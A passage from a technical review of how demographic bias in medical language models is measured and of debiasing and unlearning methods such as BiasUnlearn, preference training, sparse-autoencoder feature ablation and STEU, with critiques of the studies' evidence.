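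Ducel and colleagues argue that neither equal numbers of men and women nor the recorded proportions make an ideal target. Equal numbers would ignore anatomy, and the recorded proportions include past mistakes, because doctors tend to miss heart attacks in women and depression in men.

In a paired-case test, a difference in prevalence can justify part of the gap between a model's answers for the two patients. Suppose a woman's symptoms give her a 20% chance of a heart attack, and a man with the same symptoms has 1.5 times the odds. Her odds are 0.25, so his are 0.375, which is a 27% chance. A model could reasonably estimate his risk as seven points higher, but it should not order a heart test only for him, since both risks are high enough to warrant one.

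Racial differences in a model's output can reflect both real disease prevalence and bias. In *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write reports on 200 real patients while varying the stated race. For one set of identical symptoms, it diagnosed HIV in the Black version, tuberculosis in the Asian version and a cyst in the White version. The researchers note that, in US statistics, HIV is more common among Black patients and tuberculosis among Asian patients. But the model also invented a safari trip to South Africa for Black men, which differences in prevalence cannot justify.

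Most testers remove cases in which the right answer might depend on the patient's gender, but their filters vary widely. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews) excluded obstetric visits and then only 22 of 9,368 cases. *DiversityMedQA* (Rawat, Moon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort 1,273 medical exam questions and removed 602, and no medical professional checked the result. If a filter removes too few cases, sound medicine is counted as bias. If it removes too many, it may exclude heart disease altogether, including the cases in which a stereotype is most likely to affect care.

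### A worked example

Suppose engineers give a model 100 cases, each in a male and a female version, and it recommends a test for 80 of the male versions and 60 of the female ones. The engineers then try to remove the bias and run the same cases again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test for both versions | 55 | 55 |
| Test for the male version only | 25 | 15 |
| Test for the female version only | 5 | 15 |
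| Test for neither | 15 | 15 |
| **Male total** | 80 | 70 |
| **Female total** | 60 | 70 |
| **Gap** | 20 | 0 |
| **Pairs with different answers** | 30 | 30 |

The gap is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, 25 − 5 = 20. The totals alone, 80 and 60, are compatible with anywhere from 20 to 60 disagreeing pairs. The direction of the disagreements shows a bias here. If gender had no systematic effect, the 30 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and by McNemar's exact test, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000.

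After the change, the gap is zero, but the recommendation still differs between versions in 30 cases. In half of these, the model recommends the test only for the woman, and in the other half only for the otherwise identical man. The model may therefore still be using gender to decide individual cases, even though the average is fair.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super put almost equal shares of men and women in the two most urgent levels, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Yet it gave the two versions different urgency levels in 43.8% of pairs. The second figure counts changes between any of the five levels, so the two are not directly comparable, but a hospital that looked only at the gap would miss thousands of changed answers.

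### Answers that change on their own

Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a language model can respond differently to the same text twice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running 16 invented cases ten times each, with identical wording, and comparing every pair of runs. Their main model changed its decision in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

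They also worked out how this instability combines with a real bias. Let p be the probability that the model recommends the test for the male version of a case, and q the probability for the female version. Two runs of the male version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the female version with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

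The first term on the right is the average instability, and only the second comes from bias. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the versions get different answers 50% of the time, compared with 49% from instability alone. A bias of ten percentage points therefore adds only one point to the share of changed answers. Counting changes is a poor way to find a small bias. The direction of the changes is far more sensitive, although opposite biases in different cases can cancel out.

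The triage results fit this account. In one condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should have made the two texts practically identical. Gemini's rate of changed answers dropped from 11.7% to 0.5%, so nearly all its changes had depended on those details. DeepSeek's rate barely moved, from 12.0% to 11.9%, which suggests that most of its changes came from instability. However, DeepSeek had originally rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male one, and this ratio fell to 1.00 without those details, so it did have a gender bias that the total number of changes hardly showed. Nemotron's rate rose from 43.8% to 63.5%, so its original rate may have little to do with gender.

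In the worked example, the same check would show what the 30 remaining disagreements mean. If the model also changes its answer in about 30 of 100 cases when it sees the same version twice, gender may have no effect. If it does so in only five, gender still affects many individual decisions. A study of bias removal should therefore report, before and after the change and for each type of decision:

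- the recommendation rate for each group as well as the gap, since a model that stops recommending the test to anyone also has a gap of zero
- the number of pairs that changed in each direction
- how often the answer changes when the same version runs twice, measured for both versions
- how often the recommendation is clinically correct for each group

### What exam questions can measure

Two widely used datasets measure only whether a model answers exam-style questions equally well for different groups. *DiversityMedQA* has 1,041 questions with the patient's gender swapped and 1,068 with an added line stating ethnicity. Rawat and colleagues ran five models on each question five times. Only Llama3-8B showed a statistically significant difference. Its accuracy was 35.1% on the original questions and 29.2% when the patient was African. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86.2% and 85.2%.

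Equal accuracy, like a zero gap, can hide changes in individual answers. If swapping the gender turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same. Rawat and colleagues found signs of this when they read the responses. Phrases such as "clutching abdomen" led some models to answer differently for men and women, although no model's accuracy differed significantly by gender.

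In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) built the Counterfactual Patient Variations dataset from 1,734 difficult cases in the medical journal *JAMA*, each with four possible answers. They excluded cases about pregnancy or women's health and any that already mentioned ethnicity. They then wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of the cases and gave the patients Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White backgrounds.

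In the first experiment, with three GPT models, varying only the patient's gender changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. When ethnicity also varied, all three models were 1.4 to 2.3 points less accurate on Black patients than on patients with no stated ethnicity. GPT-3.5 was also 3.8 points more accurate on male cases than on neutral ones. Fine-tuning to reduce such gaps had mixed results.

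They also asked the models to explain their answers, converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it leaned towards typically male or female language. For Arab patients, one change of prompt left GPT-3.5's accuracy unchanged but moved this score by 0.51 towards the feminine side. For patients with no stated ethnicity, the score moved by only 0.01. They concluded that a correct answer can rest on biased reasoning. The results show that explanations can change when accuracy does not, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning, because feminine wording is not in itself a clinical error and no clinician reviewed the explanations.

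### Bias in free text

Clinicians mostly use these models to write and summarise, so a test that records only which answer the model chooses can miss much of the harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) points out that a model can still give the right answer while adding assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, pain or willingness to take medicine. These assumptions may change what a clinician asks or how they describe the patient in the notes.

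One study added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions and compared six models' responses with their responses to the original questions. The chosen answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, and an automated judge flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes in the explanations. Both figures probably overestimate bias. If a question did not open with the patient's age, the added sentence gave it as 45, even when the patient was a newborn. Some answers would also have changed if the models had been run again on the same text. No clinician checked the flags, and more than half were categorized as "Other".

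Adiba and Beheshti (2025), in *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, looked for less obvious biases, especially those that appear only when several patient details combine. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a set of facts stored as linked pairs, such as a patient linked to a symptom or a city:

1. Software extracts these facts from a clinical text.
2. One language model turns them into a patient description, and another writes versions with different combinations of age, gender and location.
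3. The model under test lists the facts in each version, adds whatever it associates with them, and then suggests causes for the symptoms.
4. A judge model scores the answer for bias from 0 to 1.

In the third step, the model lists its associations. With GPT-4o as both the tested model and the judge, the combined score for age, gender and location rose from 0.22 on the original *DiversityMedQA* questions to 0.41 on the new versions, and to 0.69 when the model also listed its associations.

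Adiba and Beheshti treat a higher score as better detection, but it could equally come from false alarms. For example, location is a legitimate clue to malaria, but a judge may still count its use as bias. The judges also disagreed, with three giving Mistral-7B's answers to the original questions combined scores of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.45. In a check with 15 people, a majority thought the new method revealed more bias in all five scenarios, but the preference was statistically significant in only three. The method is useful for finding suspicious answers for a clinician to review, but its scores are too unreliable to show that a bias has gone.

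### How current models do

The best-known findings concern models that few hospitals would now choose. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots for debunked beliefs about race. Young and Matthews report that all four repeated some of them. Benkirane and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues, GPT-4 was 9% less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients.

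The largest later study found bias in every model it covered. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review article, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced scans more often for people with high incomes.

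Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. For *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 patient descriptions with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering. Both models often linked common diseases to stereotyped races and genders. By contrast, *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that irrelevant details such as names changed only 1.1% of decisions by GLM-5 and 1.3% by Claude Opus 4.6. That test used forced choices in ten high-stakes fields, including criminal justice, so it provides little evidence about bias in medical free text.

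The pain study, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence against a general bias by race or sex. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Differences in estimated pain were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The study also had far fewer cases than Mount Sinai's and did not vary income, housing or sexuality.

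The choice of model and settings mattered much more than the patient's race or sex. The White male patient used for comparison received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. A published result for one model is therefore a poor guide to a hospital's own fine-tuned version, and Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration in use.

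## Experiments on removing bias

A bias has no forget set of its own, so researchers usually use stereotyped sentences as a stand-in. The retain set contains the same sentences with a word changed to contradict the stereotype. For instance, "She works at the hospital as a nurse" might go into the forget set and "She works at the hospital as a surgeon" into the retain set.

The goal is different from that of ordinary unlearning. A model that has unlearned a patient's record should stop producing it, but a fair model must still be able to say that a woman is a nurse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, define the goal as

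p(w | x₁) = p(w | x₂)

for every neutral word w, where x₁ and x₂ are contexts that differ only in the group they mention. So "nurse" should be as likely after "he" as after "she".

### Early tests on general models

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods on four open models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. One was weight subtraction, which Ilharco and colleagues had used to make GPT-2 less toxic. Dige and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on stereotyped and abusive sentences, then subtracted 60% of the resulting weight change from the original weights.

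The other method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), tries to change only the weights responsible for the bias:

1. The model reads a short story about two people and a question the story does not answer, such as whether the man or the woman was the secretary.
2. For each block of weights, software calculates the change that would make each answer more likely.
3. It selects the blocks where the two changes differ most, on the assumption that these contribute most to the bias.
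4. It adjusts only those blocks, making the stereotyped answer less likely.

The researchers measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is 50. Subtraction lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 66.7 to 58.8 and raised its perplexity only from 8.79 to 8.89. PCGU lowered the score to 61.3 but raised perplexity to 10.80. On two of the other models, PCGU removed more bias than subtraction did but raised perplexity by almost a fifth. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, more than half of the score's original excess over 50 remained.

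### How BiasUnlearn works

Liu and colleagues designed BiasUnlearn, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, to bring the score to 50 without going past it. Its loss has three parts:

a₁ F(D_s) + a₂ L(D_a) + a₃ KL

F is the NPO loss on the stereotyped sentences, D_s, and makes them less likely. L is the ordinary training loss on their counterparts, D_a, and makes those more likely. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ weight the three terms.

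The first two terms both push the model away from the stereotype, so long training can reverse the bias, until the model favors counter-stereotyped sentences, such as those that describe women as surgeons. BiasUnlearn guards against this in two ways. First, it includes a few of the counter-stereotyped sentences in the forget set. The forget term then lowers the probability of these sentences while the retain term raises it, which slows the drift. Second, it tracks the score separately for gender, profession, race and religion. If a category's score drops below 50, it swaps that category's forget and retain sets and continues training.

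*Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2025) guards against reversing the bias more directly. It adds to the loss the squared difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, which penalizes a reversed bias as much as the original one. Without this term, training could reverse the bias completely, because the models learned new answers more easily than they unlearned old ones.

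Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time. After 1,000 training steps, GPT-2 Large had a bias score of 53.7 with the full method. The score fell to 44.7 without the mixed-in sentences and to 43.1 without the KL term, so the bias reversed in both cases. Removing the retain term did the most harm, lowering the model's language score from 93.0 to 57.7. This score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a sensible sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one.

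### What BiasUnlearn achieved

Liu and colleagues trained BiasUnlearn on one part of StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated sentences, and tested it on another part and on CrowS-Pairs. For comparison, they trained the models on the counter-stereotyped sentences alone, with no forget term. The table gives the bias scores for the two larger models.

| Test | Model | Original | Counter-stereotypes only | BiasUnlearn |
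|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all categories | Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 47.6 | 49.9 |
| StereoSet, all categories | Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | Mistral-7B | 54.7 | 54.1 | 47.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | Llama 3 8B | 59.1 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | Mistral-7B | 69.5 | 71.4 | 51.4 |
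| CrowS-Pairs, religion | Llama 3 8B | 74.3 | 51.4 | 52.4 |

On StereoSet, training on counter-stereotypes alone removed most of the bias, so teaching new associations, rather than unlearning old ones, may account for much of the improvement there. The full method's advantage is clearer on CrowS-Pairs, which was not used in its training. The full method also did little harm to general ability. Across four models, it lowered the language score by at most 1.4 points, while a competing method that edits the weights directly lowered Llama 3's score by 26 points.

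The StereoSet scores may be too favourable. The swapping rule uses scores from a development set, and the reported results come from StereoSet's own development set. Unless the researchers kept the two samples separate, training could directly optimise the reported scores.

The score is also a weaker test than the equation it stands for. A model can score a perfect 50 and still have strong preferences in individual pairs, because those preferences can cancel out. The same is true of a zero gap in a paired-case test.

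Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later got much less favourable results with BiasUnlearn, which they used in *MASCRDM* as a baseline for their own system for monitoring a model for bias during training. They worked with fine-tuning data to which they had added stereotypes. BiasUnlearn lowered the CrowS-Pairs score only from 64.5 to 61.7 for Qwen3-8B, and from 65.4 to 63.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They also used BBQ, a set of questions about two people in a story that doesn't always settle the answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 56.6% on questions the story left open, but fell from 52.6% to 41.3% on those it settled. The model had probably started to answer "can't tell" more often, even when the story gave the answer. In a hospital, that could mean ignoring a diagnosis stated in the notes. The researchers had a competing method to promote, and their setting was harder, but their results suggest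 that BiasUnlearn's original scores do not carry over easily to other settings.

### Moving the change to another model

BiasUnlearn stores its changes in a small adapter. Liu and colleagues trained adapters on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, then loaded them unchanged into the instruction-following versions. The StereoSet score fell from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama. Training adapters directly on the instruction-following versions gave 49.2 for Mistral and 48.4 for Llama. Performance on language tasks such as judging sentiment hardly changed.

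Liu and colleagues conclude that models acquire bias in pretraining (the training that produces the base model) and that it survives fine-tuning. The result fits that explanation, since an adapter made for one version would probably fail on another if fine-tuning had rebuilt the associations it acts on. But the adapter may instead add a general preference for counter-stereotypes, which could work in any closely related model, wherever that model's bias came from.

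They also predict that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased. The experiment did not test this, because they added the adapter after fine-tuning. A hospital that starts with a debiased base model and fine-tunes it on its own notes would reverse that order.

### Fine-tuning on balanced medical cases

Studies of medical models have mostly used debiasing methods other than unlearning. Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples, balanced across genders and ethnic backgrounds, from their Counterfactual Patient Variations dataset. This is ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning, because the model learns the correct answer for each version of a case and there is no forget set.

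The difference in accuracy between female and male cases narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points. However, the training took the model from being more accurate on both than on gender-neutral cases to being less accurate on both. The results for ethnicity shifted more. The table gives accuracy relative to patients with no stated ethnicity, in percentage points.

| Stated background | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
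|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between the best and worst groups grew from 6.0 to 7.9 points, and Black patients went from first to last. The figures come in steps of about half a point, which suggests roughly 200 test cases per group. A change of 2.5 points would then be about five answers, so chance could explain some of these shifts. The shifts are still a reason for a hospital that corrects one bias to measure the others again.

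Benkirane and colleagues trained a second model to write explanations, and the results were similarly uneven. Their measure of gendered language fell almost to zero in dermatology, but in cardiology, where it was already strongly masculine, it became more so.

*Towards Transfer Unlearning* (2024) reported a more encouraging side effect in an earlier experiment on GPT-2, where unlearning gender bias also reduced racial and religious bias. Both results can be right, because that experiment measured preferences between sentences, while Benkirane and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that biases can share features inside a model, so training against one may reduce or increase another.

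### Training for the same answer

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained medical models towards counterfactual fairness, which means that the answer should stay the same when only the patient's group changes. Their method uses a second model as a teacher:

1. The teacher, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that gives no race or gender.
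2. Software picks a race, ethnicity or gender at random, and the teacher adds it to the question.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. Another program compares the meaning of each answer with the teacher's. The closer answer wins.
5. The model trains on about 1,500 such comparisons.

For an answer y of n tokens, let s(y) = (β/n) log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for the answer and β is a setting. The training loss is

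log(1 + exp(−[s(winner) − s(loser) − γ]))

The loss falls as the winning answer becomes more likely relative to the losing one, and γ sets the margin the training aims for. Dividing by n stops length from deciding the outcome. This is preference training rather than unlearning, because the losing answer need not contain anything the model should forget.

Poulain and colleagues tested four models on decisions about pain relief, referrals, scans and triage. Before training, OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, was the most uneven on scans. In six of ten cases, its probability of recommending advanced imaging differed by more than 15 percentage points between two groups, and the largest difference was 35. After training, the differences shrank by varying amounts for every model and task. Meditron, another medical model, no longer had statistically significant differences in pain treatment.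 Accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical abstracts did not fall much for any model.

The method worked almost as well when each model served as its own teacher. This is plausible, because when a question has no demographic details, the model's answer can't depend on a stated group. But the answer may still reflect a default patient. If the model treats an unspecified heart patient as a man, as the French models tested by Ducel and colleagues tended to, the training would teach it to treat everyone as it treats men. This could still be an improvement if men get better care.

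Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the winning answer is simply the one closer to the teacher's, and that both answers may be fair or both unfair. They mainly report the gaps between groups rather than how often each group would be given pain relief.

### Switching off race and gender inside the model

Another approach is to find where a model represents race or gender and interfere with that part while the model runs. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model. When it invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients. The researchers copied the activations for the word "Male" from one sentence into the model as it wrote about a patient. When they at least doubled the strength of these activations in a single middle layer, every invented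 patient was a man and the text stayed fluent.

One layer could control the patient's gender, but going from 94% women to 100% men is not a fair result. Race was harder to change. It depended on both early and middle layers, and even changing several neighbouring layers together had a less complete effect.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried to remove a bias using sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In two Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" in hospital notes. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

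Strengthening the feature made the models judge more patients at risk of becoming belligerent. The share rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients had little effect. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor, so a clinician reading it would not have known that race had influenced the judgment.

Switching the feature off worked well in a simple task where a model invents a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

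| Condition | Original | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace switched off seven to nine race features at once, but this barely reduced racial bias on realistic tasks. They gave the models notes from real patients and varied only the stated race. When the larger model judged the risk of uterine fibroids, stating that the patient was Black instead of white raised the odds of "yes" by about 67%. With the race features off, the increase was still about 58%. In three of the five tasks, switching them off made no difference. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tasks, but in the cocaine task it overcorrected and made the model favour "yes" for white patients.

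Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in realistic notes, information about race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. Removing all of it could then remove medical knowledge too. Their method also leaves the weights unchanged, so even when it works, it only suppresses the bias, which returns when the model is run without the intervention.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Is it unlearning? | Tested on medical cases? | Main result |
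|---|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction | Yes, approximate | No | Modest reduction, little damage |
| PCGU | Yes, approximate | No | Modest reduction, more damage |
| BiasUnlearn | Partly, since it also teaches counter-stereotypes | No | Scores near 50 in its authors' tests, far less in a later one |
| Balanced fine-tuning | No | Yes | Slightly smaller gender gap, larger ethnicity gap |
| Preference training | No | Yes | Smaller gaps for all four models |
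| Switching off race features | No, the weights do not change | Yes | Worked on invented patients, barely on real notes |

Researchers have tested the unlearning methods on general stereotypes and the other methods on medical decisions, so no result yet shows that unlearning can remove a clinical bias. Preference training has the most consistent results of the methods tried on medical cases, but only its developers have reported them. Subtraction and BiasUnlearn are the obvious candidates for a hospital that wants to try unlearning, but the hospital would first need a forget set of biased clinical judgements. Stereotyped sentences about nurses and surgeons may have little to do with which patients get referred to a cardiologist.

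### Should a model ignore race and sex?

All these methods require someone to decide which differences to remove. The simplest rule, that a model should give the same answer for every group, suits many questions. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders looked at answers to pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity, and judged that 91% of the pairs should have had the same answer. Poulain and colleagues likewise hold that pain relief should not depend on race.

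The rule fails where biology matters. Poulain and colleagues point out that a question about complications of pregnancy has no male version, and recommend checking every case for justified differences before training. Benkirane and colleagues add that sex and hormones affect many laboratory measurements, and that trials mainly on men have led to wrong conclusions about how drugs work in women, a mistake that a model ignoring sex would repeat.

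Ahsan and Wallace reject the goal of equal rates for all groups, because it could make a model overlook relevant clinical features associated with race. But they argue that a model searching one patient's notes for signs of a disease should rely on those notes, even if the disease is more common in the patient's group.

The strength of that argument depends on how much the notes contain. In the earlier heart attack example, the woman's risk was 20% and the man's 27%. Suppose both then have a blood test result that is 50 times as likely in people with a heart attack as in people without one. Her risk becomes 93% and his 95%, so sex hardly matters. Group differences are most useful when little else is known, which is also when a stereotype can do the most harm.

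The case for using a patient's sex is generally stronger than the case for using their race. Sex directly affects anatomy and hormones, while race often stands in for something a doctor could ask about or test, such as a family history of sickle-cell disease. A reasonable default would be to remove differences by race unless a clinician can justify them, and to review differences by sex one at a time.

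The usual paired-case tests don't show whether a model has kept justified differences in its answers, because testers start by removing the cases where the answer should change. A model that ignored sex completely would pass. A hospital therefore also needs to test cases of this kind, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The same cases could go into the retain set so that training preserves the differences.

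### Does a removed bias come back?

No published study appears to have removed a bias from a medical model, fine-tuned the model further on clinical text and then measured the bias again. The nearest evidence, from other fields, is not reassuring.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) used three methods to debias seven older language models that fill in missing words, such as BERT. They then fine-tuned the models for tasks such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography. The debiased models gradually relearned social biases, which the researchers traced to unfair associations in the new training texts and to biased labels. Fine-tuning on a hospital's notes could have the same effect, since the notes record doctors' referral decisions, which may be biased.

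Arzaghi and colleagues ran a closer test on newer models, using financial data. They first made the models unlearn the association between gender and money. When asked who is poor, Llama 3.1 originally gave women 78% of the probability and men 22%. Unlearning reduced women's share to 53%. They then fine-tuned both the original and the unlearned models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. The figures below are the differences between men and women in the share of positive predictions.

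| Task | Original model, fine-tuned | Unlearned model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Income | 30.8 points | 30.3 points |
| Credit risk | 5.0 points | 11.8 points |

Unlearning had nearly removed the stereotype, but it hardly changed the decisions on employment and income, and the gap in credit risk more than doubled. The credit dataset is small, so that result may be partly due to chance. The paper's headline improvement of 82% came from a different setup, in which the researchers froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on its output.

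The old bias may have returned, or the models may have learned a new one from the financial data, in which men earn more. Arzaghi and colleagues measured the stereotype before fine-tuning and the decisions after it, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

A clinical study could test whether bias returns after unlearning by fine-tuning the original and debiased models on the same notes and running the same paired-case test at several points. It would also need some notes that show no difference in treatment between groups. If the bias returned even after training on those notes, the original unlearning had probably only suppressed it. If it returned only after training on ordinary notes, the model was relearning it from them, and no unlearning method could prevent that on its own. In either case, a hospital that updates its model every few months would have to repeat the bias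 test after each update.

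## New methods for removing medical knowledge, as tested by their authors

Unlike a bias, knowledge of a disease or a patient's name has an obvious forget set. Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers published at least four unlearning methods designed for medical models. Most of the evidence for these methods so far comes from their developers.

### Editing the words tied to one disease

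Sparse Token Embedding Unlearning (STEU) stops a classifier from assigning one diagnosis. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital that finds its heart attack labels came from an unreliable coding process. Their classifier takes a clinical note and outputs a separate probability for each of six diagnosis groups.

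The classifier first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers called the encoder then combines the embeddings so that each token's numbers reflect the surrounding text. A small final layer, the classifier head, turns the result into probabilities. STEU leaves the encoder frozen and changes only the head and a few embeddings:

1. Software scores every token t by how closely it is tied to the disease. The score is log₂[P(t | forget) / P(t | all)] × log(1 + n), where the first factor compares how common the token is in notes with the disease and in all notes, and n is how often it appears in notes with the disease.
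2. It selects the 256 tokens with the highest scores.
3. It trains the head and those 256 embeddings to give the disease a probability of zero, while keeping the other diagnoses' probabilities close to the original model's.

For example, a word that is twice as common in notes with the disease and appears there 1,000 times scores 1 × 6.9 = 6.9. A word that is four times as common but appears only five times scores 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. "Patient" is about equally common in all notes, so it scores close to zero.

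Ait Hou and colleagues tested STEU mainly on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital dataset, using a clinical version of the language model BERT with 108 million weights. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed diagnoses and false alarms.

| Method | F1, removed diagnosis | F1, other diagnoses | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
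| Gradient ascent | 0.0000 | 0.313 | 19.6% |
| Influence-weighted unlearning | 0.0000 | 0.323 | 19.6% |
| Direct suppression | 0.0000 | 0.491 | 19.6% |
| STEU | 0.0004 | 0.477 | 0.19% |

Direct suppression also trains the disease's probability towards zero, but it changes the last three encoder layers and the head. It did slightly better than STEU on both scores, but each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. STEU's clear advantage is its smaller edit, which the researchers value because a small change is easier to audit.

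It is unclear how much unlearning worsened predictions of other diagnoses, because Ait Hou and colleagues report two different results for the same model and dataset. F1 fell from 0.506 to 0.477 in one table but only to 0.504 in another. They also report success in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but four of these are weak evidence. In two, the model hardly predicted the target diagnosis even before unlearning, with an F1 below 0.04, and in two others it scored below 0.1 on the diagnoses it was meant to keep.

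### What a frozen encoder implies

STEU doesn't change the encoder's weights, so whatever the encoder learned about the disease during fine-tuning is still there. A note can also describe a heart attack through test results and drug names outside the 256 edited tokens, and the encoder will process those words as before.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the information survives. When Ait Hou and colleagues edited only the embeddings, the F1 score for the unwanted diagnosis fell from 0.469 to 0.276, and editing 1,024 tokens instead of 256 made no difference. The original head could therefore still extract much of the information about the diagnosis from the encoder's output. The score dropped to almost zero only when they also retrained the head. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that a small set of embeddings holds much of the information about a diagnosis.

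F1 is also a poor measure of removal here. Each diagnosis has its own output in the head, and each output includes a constant called a bias (unrelated to unfair treatment). Setting the constant for heart attacks to a huge negative number would stop the model from ever predicting one and leave its other five outputs unchanged. This one-number edit would match or beat every method in the table on both F1 scores without removing any knowledge. Ait Hou and colleagues argue that changing the head alone often disturbs related diagnoses, but they report no experiment testing this.

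A direct test would be to train a probe to predict the diagnosis from the unlearned encoder's activations. Its accuracy would need to be compared with that of a probe trained on a model that never learned the label, because the note describes the disease, so a probe could partly succeed on any competent encoder.

The researchers call their goal "behavioral" unlearning and state that it does not guarantee the removal of any training example. STEU may be enough for a hospital that has unreliable labels and mainly needs the code to stop appearing, but it would not be suitable for a patient who has withdrawn consent.

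### Resetting the last layer to remove names

SANI is for hospitals that want to share a fine-tuned model without sharing the names and other identifiers in its training notes. Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, start with a list of words the model should not produce. It includes direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones, which can identify a patient in combination. The method then has two phases:

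1. **Erasure.** Software resets a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer, which turns the earlier layers' output into a choice of word.
2. **Repair.** The model trains again on the same notes, but never has to predict a listed word. BERT can still see the listed words as context when it predicts others.

Boutet and Magnana fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, each with just over 100 million weights, on 928 discharge summaries in which earlier researchers had replaced the real identifiers with realistic invented ones. Fine-tuning took 64 passes through the summaries, and SANI took 13 more, about 20% of the original computation.

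They measured privacy on a scale where 1 means that the model predicts no identifiers and 0 that it reproduces all of them. They compared SANI with three alternatives:

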